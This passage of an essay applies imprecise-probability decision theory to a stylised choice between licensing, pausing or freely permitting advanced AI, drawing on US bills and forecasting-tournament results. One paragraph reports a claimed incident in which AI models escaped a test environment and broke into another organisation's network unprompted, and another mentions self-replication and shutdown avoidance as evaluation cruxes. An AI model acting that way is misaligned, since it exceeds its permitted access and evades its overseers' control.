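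A tie-break can also make the value of evidence depend on options the person would not take. In Levi's example, nothing is known about which of two hypotheses is true. One gamble pays 55 under the first hypothesis and loses 45 under the second. If the only alternative is to take nothing, both options are E-admissible and taking nothing is safer. If a second gamble with the payoffs reversed is also available, one of the gambles has an expected value of at least 5 whatever the probabilities. Taking nothing is then no longer E-admissible, and the person has to pick a gamble that could lose 45.

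Learning which hypothesis is true before choosing would leave the person's guarantee at 0 if only the first gamble were on offer, but would raise it from −45 to 55 if both were. Levi accepts that his rule makes choices from different menus inconsistent, and regards this as a natural result of having no complete ranking of the options.

In Levi's view, a second-stage rule expresses what a person cares about once expected value can't settle the choice, not a pessimistic judgment about probabilities. The rule is optional, and other people may use different ones. If Levi is right, two governments with the same evidence can put different values on a test without either making a mistake.

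### Permissible choices that combine badly

A tie-break has to coordinate the choices made after different results, as well as settle each one. With the 70% test, pausing is permissible after a positive result and proceeding is permissible after a negative one. A plan to do both is worth $7-34p$. Always licensing, regardless of the result, is worth $6-20p$, which is better by at least 0.40 at every $p$ in the range. Tossing a coin after each result is also worse than always licensing, by between 0.20 and 2.30.

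*Choosing How to Choose* (2025) finds that such problems are common. Popular rules for imprecise probabilities often require people to coordinate their picks across different possible decisions, as expected utility theory would, and often forbid them to choose at random among the options they have not rejected. A lecture handout, *choosing from a point of view*, calls a decision theory weakly self-undermining if it forbids some ways of picking among its own permitted options. Someone who holds such a theory would not be happy to let just anyone who shares it choose for them.

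*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) raises the same kind of problem with two bets that together guarantee a gain of 5. Elga puts the probability of the event between 10% and 80%. The first bet is worth taking if the probability is below 60%, and the second if it is above 40%, so permissive rules seem to allow refusing both.

A rule could avoid this by fixing exact betting odds, for example by using the midpoint of the range. But someone with a range of 10% to 80% would then have to value a \$100 ticket on the event at exactly \$45. Elga objects that if the evidence is too vague to support a probability of exactly 45%, it is also too vague to support a price of exactly \$45.

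He also considers three repairs that leave single choices open but rule out refusing both bets:

- *Narrowing*: acting changes the person's probabilities. Refusing the first bet narrows the range to 60%–80%, so the person then accepts the second.
- *Planning*: a person who refuses the first bet also forms a plan to accept the second, and keeps to it.
- *Sequences*: each refusal is rational, but the series of two refusals is not.

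The first repair narrows a credal set without any evidence. Elga points out that it would require someone who puts on a rain poncho to become more confident of rain, though their choice of clothes tells them nothing about the weather. He objects to the other two repairs by imagining Sally, who cares only about money. Accepting the second bet has the same consequences for her whether or not she has already refused the first, and the same is true of refusing the second. Elga concludes that rationality can't require her to accept the second bet in one case and not in the other.

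This argument is strongest against people who don't look ahead. Sahlin and Weirich's *Unsharp sharpness* defends Γ-maximin against it, and Elga's *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012) concedes that this rule escapes the argument. Someone who uses Γ-maximin can foresee that if they accept the first bet they will also accept the second, because both together guarantee 5, and that if they refuse the first they will also refuse the second and end up with 0. They therefore accept the first. Levi's second-stage rule leads to the same choices by the same reasoning.

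Levi had already answered a similar worry more simply. He argued that a person who expects both offers should treat them as one decision, and that a person who does not expect the second has nothing to worry about when deciding on the first. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's principles of rationality are too strong, and that people with imprecise probabilities can make a reasonable series of decisions.

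Sud (2014) instead tries to meet all of Elga's requirements. Bradley (2019) explains in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories* that, under Sud's rule, people should avoid a first step that could lead to a series of choices that is not best under any function. Refusing the first bet is such a step. Bradley also discusses Sarah Moss's suggestion that people identify with one function in their credal set and rarely switch to another. Another view he discusses is Susanna Rinard's, that it is indeterminate whether each refusal is permissible, but refusing both is definitely impermissible.

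Bradley objects that these three theories forbid too much. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue", because they prefer known chances. Suppose someone makes both choices before two separate draws. The first choice is best only if the share of blue marbles is at most 1/3, and the second only if it is at least 1/3. Someone who evaluates both choices by one probability function can make them only if that function gives blue a probability of exactly 1/3, and even then a tiny bonus for betting on blue would change the first choice. Bradley thinks a theory of imprecise probabilities should permit this preference, since accommodating it is one of the main reasons for having such a theory.

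A less strict requirement would apply maximality to whole series of choices. It would forbid refusing both of Elga's bets, because accepting both is better under every function. It would still permit the preference for known chances, because the pair of bets on "red" and "not red" has an expected value of exactly 1, and no other pair is worth more than that under every function. It would also forbid the government's bad plan for the 70% test. It would not satisfy Elga, since what Sally may do would still depend on what she had already refused. But it would show that permissive rules don't have to allow a series of choices that is worse than another under every function.

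### One best guess

*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, a forum post with the same title as Elga's paper, agrees with him that we should use a single probability function. Its author is therefore not worried by an argument that altruists can never justify preferring one action to another, because that argument relies on imprecise probabilities. In the policy example, a government whose best guess was 0.25 would license the system if it could not test. It would value the 80% test at 1.90, and would pause after a positive result and license after a negative one. It would have no tie to break and no reason to avoid free evidence.

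Updating a best guess is different from taking the midpoint of the range each time. After a positive result, a best guess of 0.25 becomes 0.571, but the midpoint of the updated range is 0.517. Elga credits Moss with showing that someone who follows the midpoint rule may bet in a way that no precise probability function would justify.

Acting on a single guess makes choices coherent, but the guess is still arbitrary. Elga requires each rational person to have precise probabilities but leaves open whether everyone with the same evidence must have the same ones. One minister might put the probability of danger at 0.17 and value the test at 0.98, while another puts it at 0.30 and values the test at 2.52. At a fee of 1.50, the first would refuse the test and the second would buy it. The evidence narrows the probability only to between 0.1 and 0.4, so it does not favour either minister.

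## When more evidence about AI risk leaves several policies permissible

More research may not settle the argument between the two ministers who put the danger at 0.17 and 0.30. A large study can leave both licensing and pausing permissible, while a small one can rule out one of them. The outcome depends on where the new range lies relative to the probabilities at which the best policy changes, and on whether the danger is the only thing in doubt.

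### Three policies and their American counterparts

The options in the policy example correspond roughly to proposals in Washington as of December 2026. The voluntary framework in a June 2 executive order is the closest to letting developers proceed. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, describes it as an effort to promote innovation and security with the private sector. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the government gets up to 30 days of access to a covered model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14.

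Licensing resembles the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3. The Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with independent organisations doing the checking. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two rival bills. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

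The nearest thing to a pause is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would stop advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a review process in place. It would also permanently ban systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violations. None of these bills is law.

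The example matches actual policy only loosely. The June order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the Center for American Progress argues that the administration's other steps, including the Commerce Department's June 12 export controls, amount to one. Hashim and colleagues likewise think the MONITOR Act would formalise what the administration already does. Approval before release is also less like the example's "license" than like a plan to test each system and then license it or hold it back.

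The payoffs in the example are still invented, because nobody has estimated the gains and losses from these bills on a common scale. The calculations below therefore show how evidence bears on this kind of choice, and they don't favour any of the bills.

### Which side of the threshold

In the example, licensing is the best policy when the probability of danger, $p$, is between 0.05 and 0.3, and pausing is best above 0.3. The evidence supports any $p$ from 0.1 to 0.4. Suppose research narrows that range.

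| Range of $p$ | Value of licensing | E-admissible | Most that pausing could cost | Most that licensing could cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.40 | −2 to 4 | license, pause | 4 | 2 |
| 0.20 to 0.32 | −0.4 to 2 | license, pause | 2 | 0.4 |
| 0.20 to 0.28 | 0.4 to 2 | license | – | – |
| 0.29 to 0.31 | −0.2 to 0.2 | license, pause | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.06 to 0.29 | 0.2 to 4.8 | license | – | – |

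Narrowing the range from 0.30 wide to 0.12 wide does not change which policies are permissible. Lowering the upper end by another 0.04 rules out pausing, and all four decision rules then permit only licensing. The last two rows show that the width matters little. A range 0.02 wide leaves two policies permissible because it contains 0.3, while a range more than eleven times as wide leaves only one because it does not include 0.3.

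The research behind the second row still helped, because it halved the largest loss an arbitrary choice could cause for a government inclined to pause, and cut it by four fifths for one inclined to license. The choice matters least near the threshold, where it is hardest to settle.

The amount of data needed therefore depends on the answer. Suppose, optimistically, that the new system were one more draw from a class of comparable systems, so that the imprecise Dirichlet model applied with two imaginary draws. If 3 of 15 earlier systems had been dangerous, $p$ would lie between 0.176 and 0.294, and only licensing would be permissible. If 14 of 50 had been dangerous, $p$ would lie between 0.269 and 0.308, and both policies would remain permissible. At that rate, we would need data on about 75 systems to rule out pausing.

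The odds of danger are 1/19 at the lower threshold and 3/7 at the upper one, a ratio of about 8.1. After any test of known accuracy, the ratio between the odds at the two ends of the government's range is still 6, so the range can fit between the thresholds, but only narrowly. A negative result from a test that is right 65% of the time puts $p$ between 0.056 and 0.264, which makes licensing the only permissible policy under E-admissibility and maximality. After a negative result from a 60% accurate test, pausing is still permissible, and after one from a 70% accurate test, proceeding has become permissible.

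Evidence can also settle one policy much more easily than another. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues in *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* that the main uncertainty about AI risk is ignorance, not randomness. It gives the example of a die that definitely has a star on one side and may have one on three more. The probability of rolling a star is then between 1/6, which CSET calls the belief, and 4/6, the plausibility.

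In the policy example, a star stands for danger. Licensing and pausing are both E-admissible at the start, and we then turn over the three doubtful sides one at a time. A single star raises the bottom of the range to 1/3, which is above 0.3, so pausing becomes the only permissible policy whatever the other two sides show. Pausing is ruled out only if all three sides are blank, because after two blanks the top of the range is still 1/3, which is above 0.3.

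Further evidence can be valuable even when only one policy remains permissible. With $p$ between 0.20 and 0.28, licensing is the only permissible policy without a test, but the government's 80% test has a classical value between 1.28 and 2.27 because a positive result would lead the government to pause instead. Under E-admissibility, the government must buy that test at any price below 1.28.

### Doubts about the policy itself

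So far only the danger has been uncertain. But a licensing scheme might work badly. Let $d$ be the payoff from licensing a system that turns out to be dangerous, which the example has fixed at −14, and suppose that it could be as low as −34. Licensing is then worth

$$6(1-p)+dp,$$

and it is better than pausing only when $p$ is below $6/(6-d)$. That threshold is 0.3 if $d$ is −14 and 0.15 if $d$ is −34. Someone who knew that $p$ was exactly 0.2 would still not know which side of the threshold they were on. Licensing would be worth anything from −2 to 2, and pausing would be worth 0. No improvement in the forecast can help, since the forecast is already exact. The government needs to find out whether $d$ is above or below −24.

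To put a number on this, suppose that licensing either works, with $d=-14$, or fails, with $d=-34$, and that the evidence supports any probability from 0.25 to 0.75 that it works. The same policies are available as before, and $p$ is 0.2.

| Evidence on offer | Classical value across the credal set |
|---|---|
| Confirmation that $p$ is 0.2 | 0 |
| A study that reveals whether licensing works | 0.50 to 1.00 |
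| The 80% test of the system | 2.08 to 2.88 |

A study of licensing is worth more than a better forecast of the risk, but less than a test that helps tell whether this particular system is dangerous. People tend to call both the forecast and the test "evidence about AI risk", but the forecast gives the proportion of such systems that are dangerous, while the test helps identify which ones are.

Some factors that determine whether licensing works are easy to observe. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that requires models to be evaluated before release by CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI standards centre. CAISI can't block a release, and the developer may go ahead if CAISI misses its deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement is binding only to the extent that CAISI's staff and tools can keep pace with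 new models.

That gives the invented numbers a concrete reading. Let $w$ be the share of dangerous systems that the evaluator reviews in time, with a payoff of −14 for those and −34 for the ones it misses. Licensing beats pausing if

$$w>2-\frac{0.3}{p}.$$

The evaluator has to reach half of the dangerous systems at $p=0.2$ and 80% of them at $p=0.25$. For a government in this position, counting evaluators and unfinished reviews would do more to settle the choice than forecasting the behaviour of machines that don't exist yet, and it takes much less work.

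The example may also be wrong to give pausing a payoff of 0 even if the danger is real, since someone else could build the system. In a letter to the administration, senators led by Gillibrand complained that the administration's unpredictable handling of access to American models was pushing customers towards Chinese models with downloadable weights (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). A pause could have the same effect on a larger scale. If pausing lost more than 5 when the danger was real, and licensing lost no more than before, licensing would be better at every $p$ from 0.1 to 0.4. The government could then rule out pausing without learning anything new about the risk.

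### What forecasters expected to change their minds

The best data on how much evidence about the risk itself can be expected to narrow opinion come from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people predict rare and distant events. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to the *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, 169 people took part in four stages and were rewarded for accurate forecasts and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Some were experts in particular risks, and others were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term prediction. The two groups disagreed widely about AI.

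A follow-up in April and May 2023 investigated why. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 11 people sceptical of the risk and 11 concerned about it spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts, and the concerned group were all experts.

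| | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI has severe negative effects within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Date when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The gap between the two groups narrowed by about a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group lowered its estimates of the risk, and many participants did not attribute their change of view to the arguments. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why the gap stayed so wide.

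The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and were expected to shift their forecasts. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said demonstrations would move them. The concerned group would be reassured if years went by without any. But participants expected one of the top cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for the median pair.

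A later incident bears on that question. According to the senators' letter, OpenAI models escaped their testing environment during an internal evaluation in July 2026 and broke into another organisation's network without being instructed to. This is the kind of demonstration the sceptics had in mind, though it may not satisfy the wording of the crux because it isn't a finding of self-replication or resistance to shutdown. Nobody seems to have asked the sceptics whether it changed their forecasts.

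Two further results make quick agreement unlikely. The groups' best questions were mostly different, with the concerned participants wanting to know about progress in alignment research and the sceptics about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power. Answering one group's questions would therefore often leave the other group's views unchanged. Near-term economic effects, which take up much of the public debate, were weak cruxes for both groups.

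FRI has also tried to find better questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to build simple networks of questions in which each answer bears on the next. *Conditional Trees* (2024), by the forecasting site Metaculus, describes the study, which involved 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalists. Its final question was whether AI would reduce the human population to below 5,000 before 2100. The researchers picked the four nearer-term questions that were most informative about this outcome. Metaculus then asked the public how likely the outcome would be given each possible answer to those four questions.

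Scores like these measure information, and a government needs something slightly different. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* ranks questions by mutual information, which is the amount by which an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the final outcome. Take someone in the policy example whose probability of danger is 0.25, and two questions they might ask:

- The first has a 17% chance of lowering the probability to 0.06 and an 83% chance of raising it to 0.29. It removes 4.5% of the uncertainty, as mutual information measures it.
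- The second is equally likely to move the probability to 0.19 or to 0.31, and removes 1.7%.

The first is more than twice as informative as the second, but it is worth nothing because licensing is best either way. The second is worth 0.1 because it might lead to a pause. A list of cruxes for a government would have to start from the government's thresholds.

### Can a spread of forecasts serve as a credal set?

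For illustration, suppose the two medians from the adversarial collaboration, 0.12% and 20%, are the ends of a credal set for $p$, the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100. We also keep the example's payoffs, though they are far too mild for such an event. Proceeding and licensing are then E-admissible, and pausing isn't. The result was the same with the starting medians, and would still be the same after a crux had closed a twentieth of the gap.

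On these numbers, no test of agreed accuracy could leave licensing as the only permissible policy. The odds at the top of the range are about 208 times those at the bottom, and the range would fit between the thresholds only if that ratio were 8.1 or less. One negative result from a test that is right 83% of the time would leave only proceeding. Ruling out proceeding would take three positive results with independent errors, and leaving only pausing would take four. After three positive results, the concerned group would be at 97% and the sceptics at 12%.

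As in the policy example, a positive result from the 80% test would widen the range, raising the sceptics' estimate from 0.12% to 0.48% and the concerned group's from 20% to 50%.

But the range of opinions among forecasters can differ from the range that the evidence leaves open. FRI chose the participants because they disagreed strongly, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, helped to find the concerned group. Different participants would have produced a different range. E-admissibility is especially sensitive to who is included, because adding one forecaster with an extreme view can make another policy permissible. A range built from medians has the opposite problem, since it leaves out everyone whose view lies beyond them.

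The forecasts aren't independent readings of the evidence either, because both groups found it highly informative whether their peers would change their minds. The wording of the questions also matters. In late 2025, FRI reported that the average member of its regular panel of experts on AI progress gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030 and a 28% chance to a slow one. A critic objected that FRI's wording of the question didn't justify presenting the answers as plain probabilities.

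The estimates also have to be about the right event. If "danger" meant severe negative effects over the next thousand years, the same two groups would give a range of 30% to 40%, which is much narrower and higher than before. With the example's payoffs, pausing would be the best policy across this range, tying with licensing at exactly 30%. This isn't a case for pausing, because the payoffs should change along with the definition of danger. But the narrower range does show that much of the disagreement is about timing.

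Past accuracy might show which forecasters to drop. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks the 38 of 172 tournament questions that have now resolved. Nearly everyone underestimated AI, and the superforecasters underestimated it most.

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Result on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% |
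| Result on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Result on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Fast progress in language models drove all four outcomes, so they aren't independent. If they were, the experts would have given the full set about 65 times the probability the superforecasters did, and an updating rule that discards functions for predicting badly would drop the superforecasters, along with their low estimates of risk. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and neither the typical expert nor the typical superforecaster beat a simple extrapolation of the trend. FRI found no significant correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risk. So the record gives little reason to trust either end of the range more than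 the other, though it is a good reason to doubt anyone who expects AI progress to be slow.

The best argument for combining the forecasts into one number comes from the same data, in which taking the median of many participants improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. That is a strong reason to combine forecasts when everyone is roughly right, but a weaker one when two camps are as far apart as these. The ordinary average of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%, which favours licensing. Averaging the odds geometrically, another standard method, gives 1.7%, which favours proceeding. The choice of policy would then depend on the choice of formula, and choosing a formula is no less arbitrary than picking one of the permissible policies outright.

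For a government with no expert view of its own, the spread is still a useful warning that the evidence doesn't compel one answer. CSET's approach seems a better way to build the set of permissible policies, because it starts from what the evidence establishes and what it fails to exclude, and doesn't depend on who happened to take part.

### When distant effects swamp the comparison

Some philosophers think the problem extends well beyond ranges that cross a threshold. Andreas Mogensen argued in *Maximal Cluelessness* that the largest effects of our actions are probably in the far future, and that we have almost no idea how large they are or even whether they are good or bad. If a person's credal set reflects that ignorance, almost any two serious options will each be better under some function in the set, so maximality will permit both. Mogensen's example is a choice between giving to a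 charity that prevents malaria and giving to one that grants wishes to sick children. Most people who want to do as much good as possible think the first is obviously better.

The policy example can show the same effect. With $p$ between 0.20 and 0.28, licensing beats pausing by between 0.4 and 2. If we also count the long-run difference between the two policies, and its expected value could be anything from −10 to 10 whatever $p$ is, then licensing's advantage could be anything from −9.6 to 12, and both policies are permissible again. Both would remain permissible even if we learned $p$ exactly or halved the long-run range twice. Licensing becomes the only permissible policy when the long-run range extends less than 0.4 below zero.

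Gathering more evidence doesn't avoid the problem, because research has long-run effects of its own. It might speed up AI development or give a government false confidence. If running the test also had long-run effects worth between −10 and 10, the range of prices at which E-admissibility permits both buying and declining it would widen from 0.96–2.52 to between −9.04 and 12.52. A government could then permissibly turn down the test even if offered 9 to run it.

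Anthony DiGiovanni makes a related argument in recent essays. He emphasises unawareness, which means that people can't list all the possibilities that matter, so even a wide range of probabilities over the ones they have thought of may understate their ignorance. He concludes that impartial concern for everyone, now and in the future, gives much less guidance than altruists who work on AI and other long-term problems tend to assume.

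One reply is that many unknown effects should cancel out. If there is no more reason to expect a good surprise from licensing than a bad one, every reasonable function might put the expected difference at zero. Hilary Greaves, whose work Mogensen builds on, accepts this for cases of pure ignorance, such as how helping someone across the road affects who is born centuries later. She doubts that it applies when there are specific reasons on both sides that nobody knows how to weigh. AI policy looks like such a case, because licensing may build institutions that later prevent a disaster but may also entrench the companies that cause one.

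Someone could also replace maximality with a rule that always gives an answer, but the answer may then depend on which policy the unknown long-run effects are assigned to. Suppose they are assigned to licensing. Its lower expectation is −9.6, so Γ-maximin selects pausing. If they are instead assigned to pausing, with the sign reversed, the lower expectation of pausing is −10 and that of licensing is 0.4, so Γ-maximin selects licensing, even though the difference between the policies is the same in every state. Using a single probability function avoids this problem but requires a best guess about the far future that the evidence doesn't support.

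A more promising reply is to limit what the argument covers. The argument depends on giving the far future its full weight, which a government answerable to living citizens need not do. If the government sets aside effects that it can't assess even roughly, the comparison returns to the lead of 0.4 to 2, and only licensing is permissible. But it is hard to justify setting aside what may be the most important consequences of the decision. Even if the government counts these effects, its ignorance of them doesn't make every policy permissible. If proceeding and licensing have the same unknown long-run effects, these cancel, and with $p$ above 0.05 maximality still rejects proceeding.

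### What to do before the evidence arrives

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats incomplete evidence as a normal condition of AI policy. Governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) calls this the "evidence dilemma" in its account of why Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047. Newsom agreed that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

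Framing the dilemma as a choice between acting and waiting leaves out what happens during the wait. Suppose the government's 80% test is free but takes time, and a quarter of everything at stake, good and bad, falls within that time. The government will follow the result once it has it. Letting developers proceed during the wait is worse than licensing them, by 1 at $p=0.1$ and by 7 at $p=0.4$. Waiting for more evidence doesn't justify letting developers proceed by default, because the existing evidence already rules that out.

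Licensing and pausing are both still permissible as stopgaps, and a wrong choice between them costs at most 1, compared with 4 for a permanent one. That is true only if the government can change course. A developer that releases a model's weights can't take them back, so licensing may be irreversible. In that case, compare licensing now with pausing until the result arrives, then proceeding if it is negative and continuing the pause if it is positive:

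$$\tfrac34(8-26p)=6-19.5p\;>\;6-20p.$$

The short pause is slightly better at every $p$ in the range, even for someone who is sure that $p$ is 0.1 and would have licensed the system at once if no test were coming. If the wait took up half of what is at stake instead of a quarter, pausing would lose more, and licensing immediately would be permissible again.

The length of the wait therefore deserves as much attention as the quality of the evidence. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider the act's biggest problem, though the Commerce Secretary would have emergency powers to halt development almost immediately. The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has no fixed length. It would last until the new agency was ready to review models, so the losses from waiting would depend on how quickly Congress and the agency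 could set up the tests.
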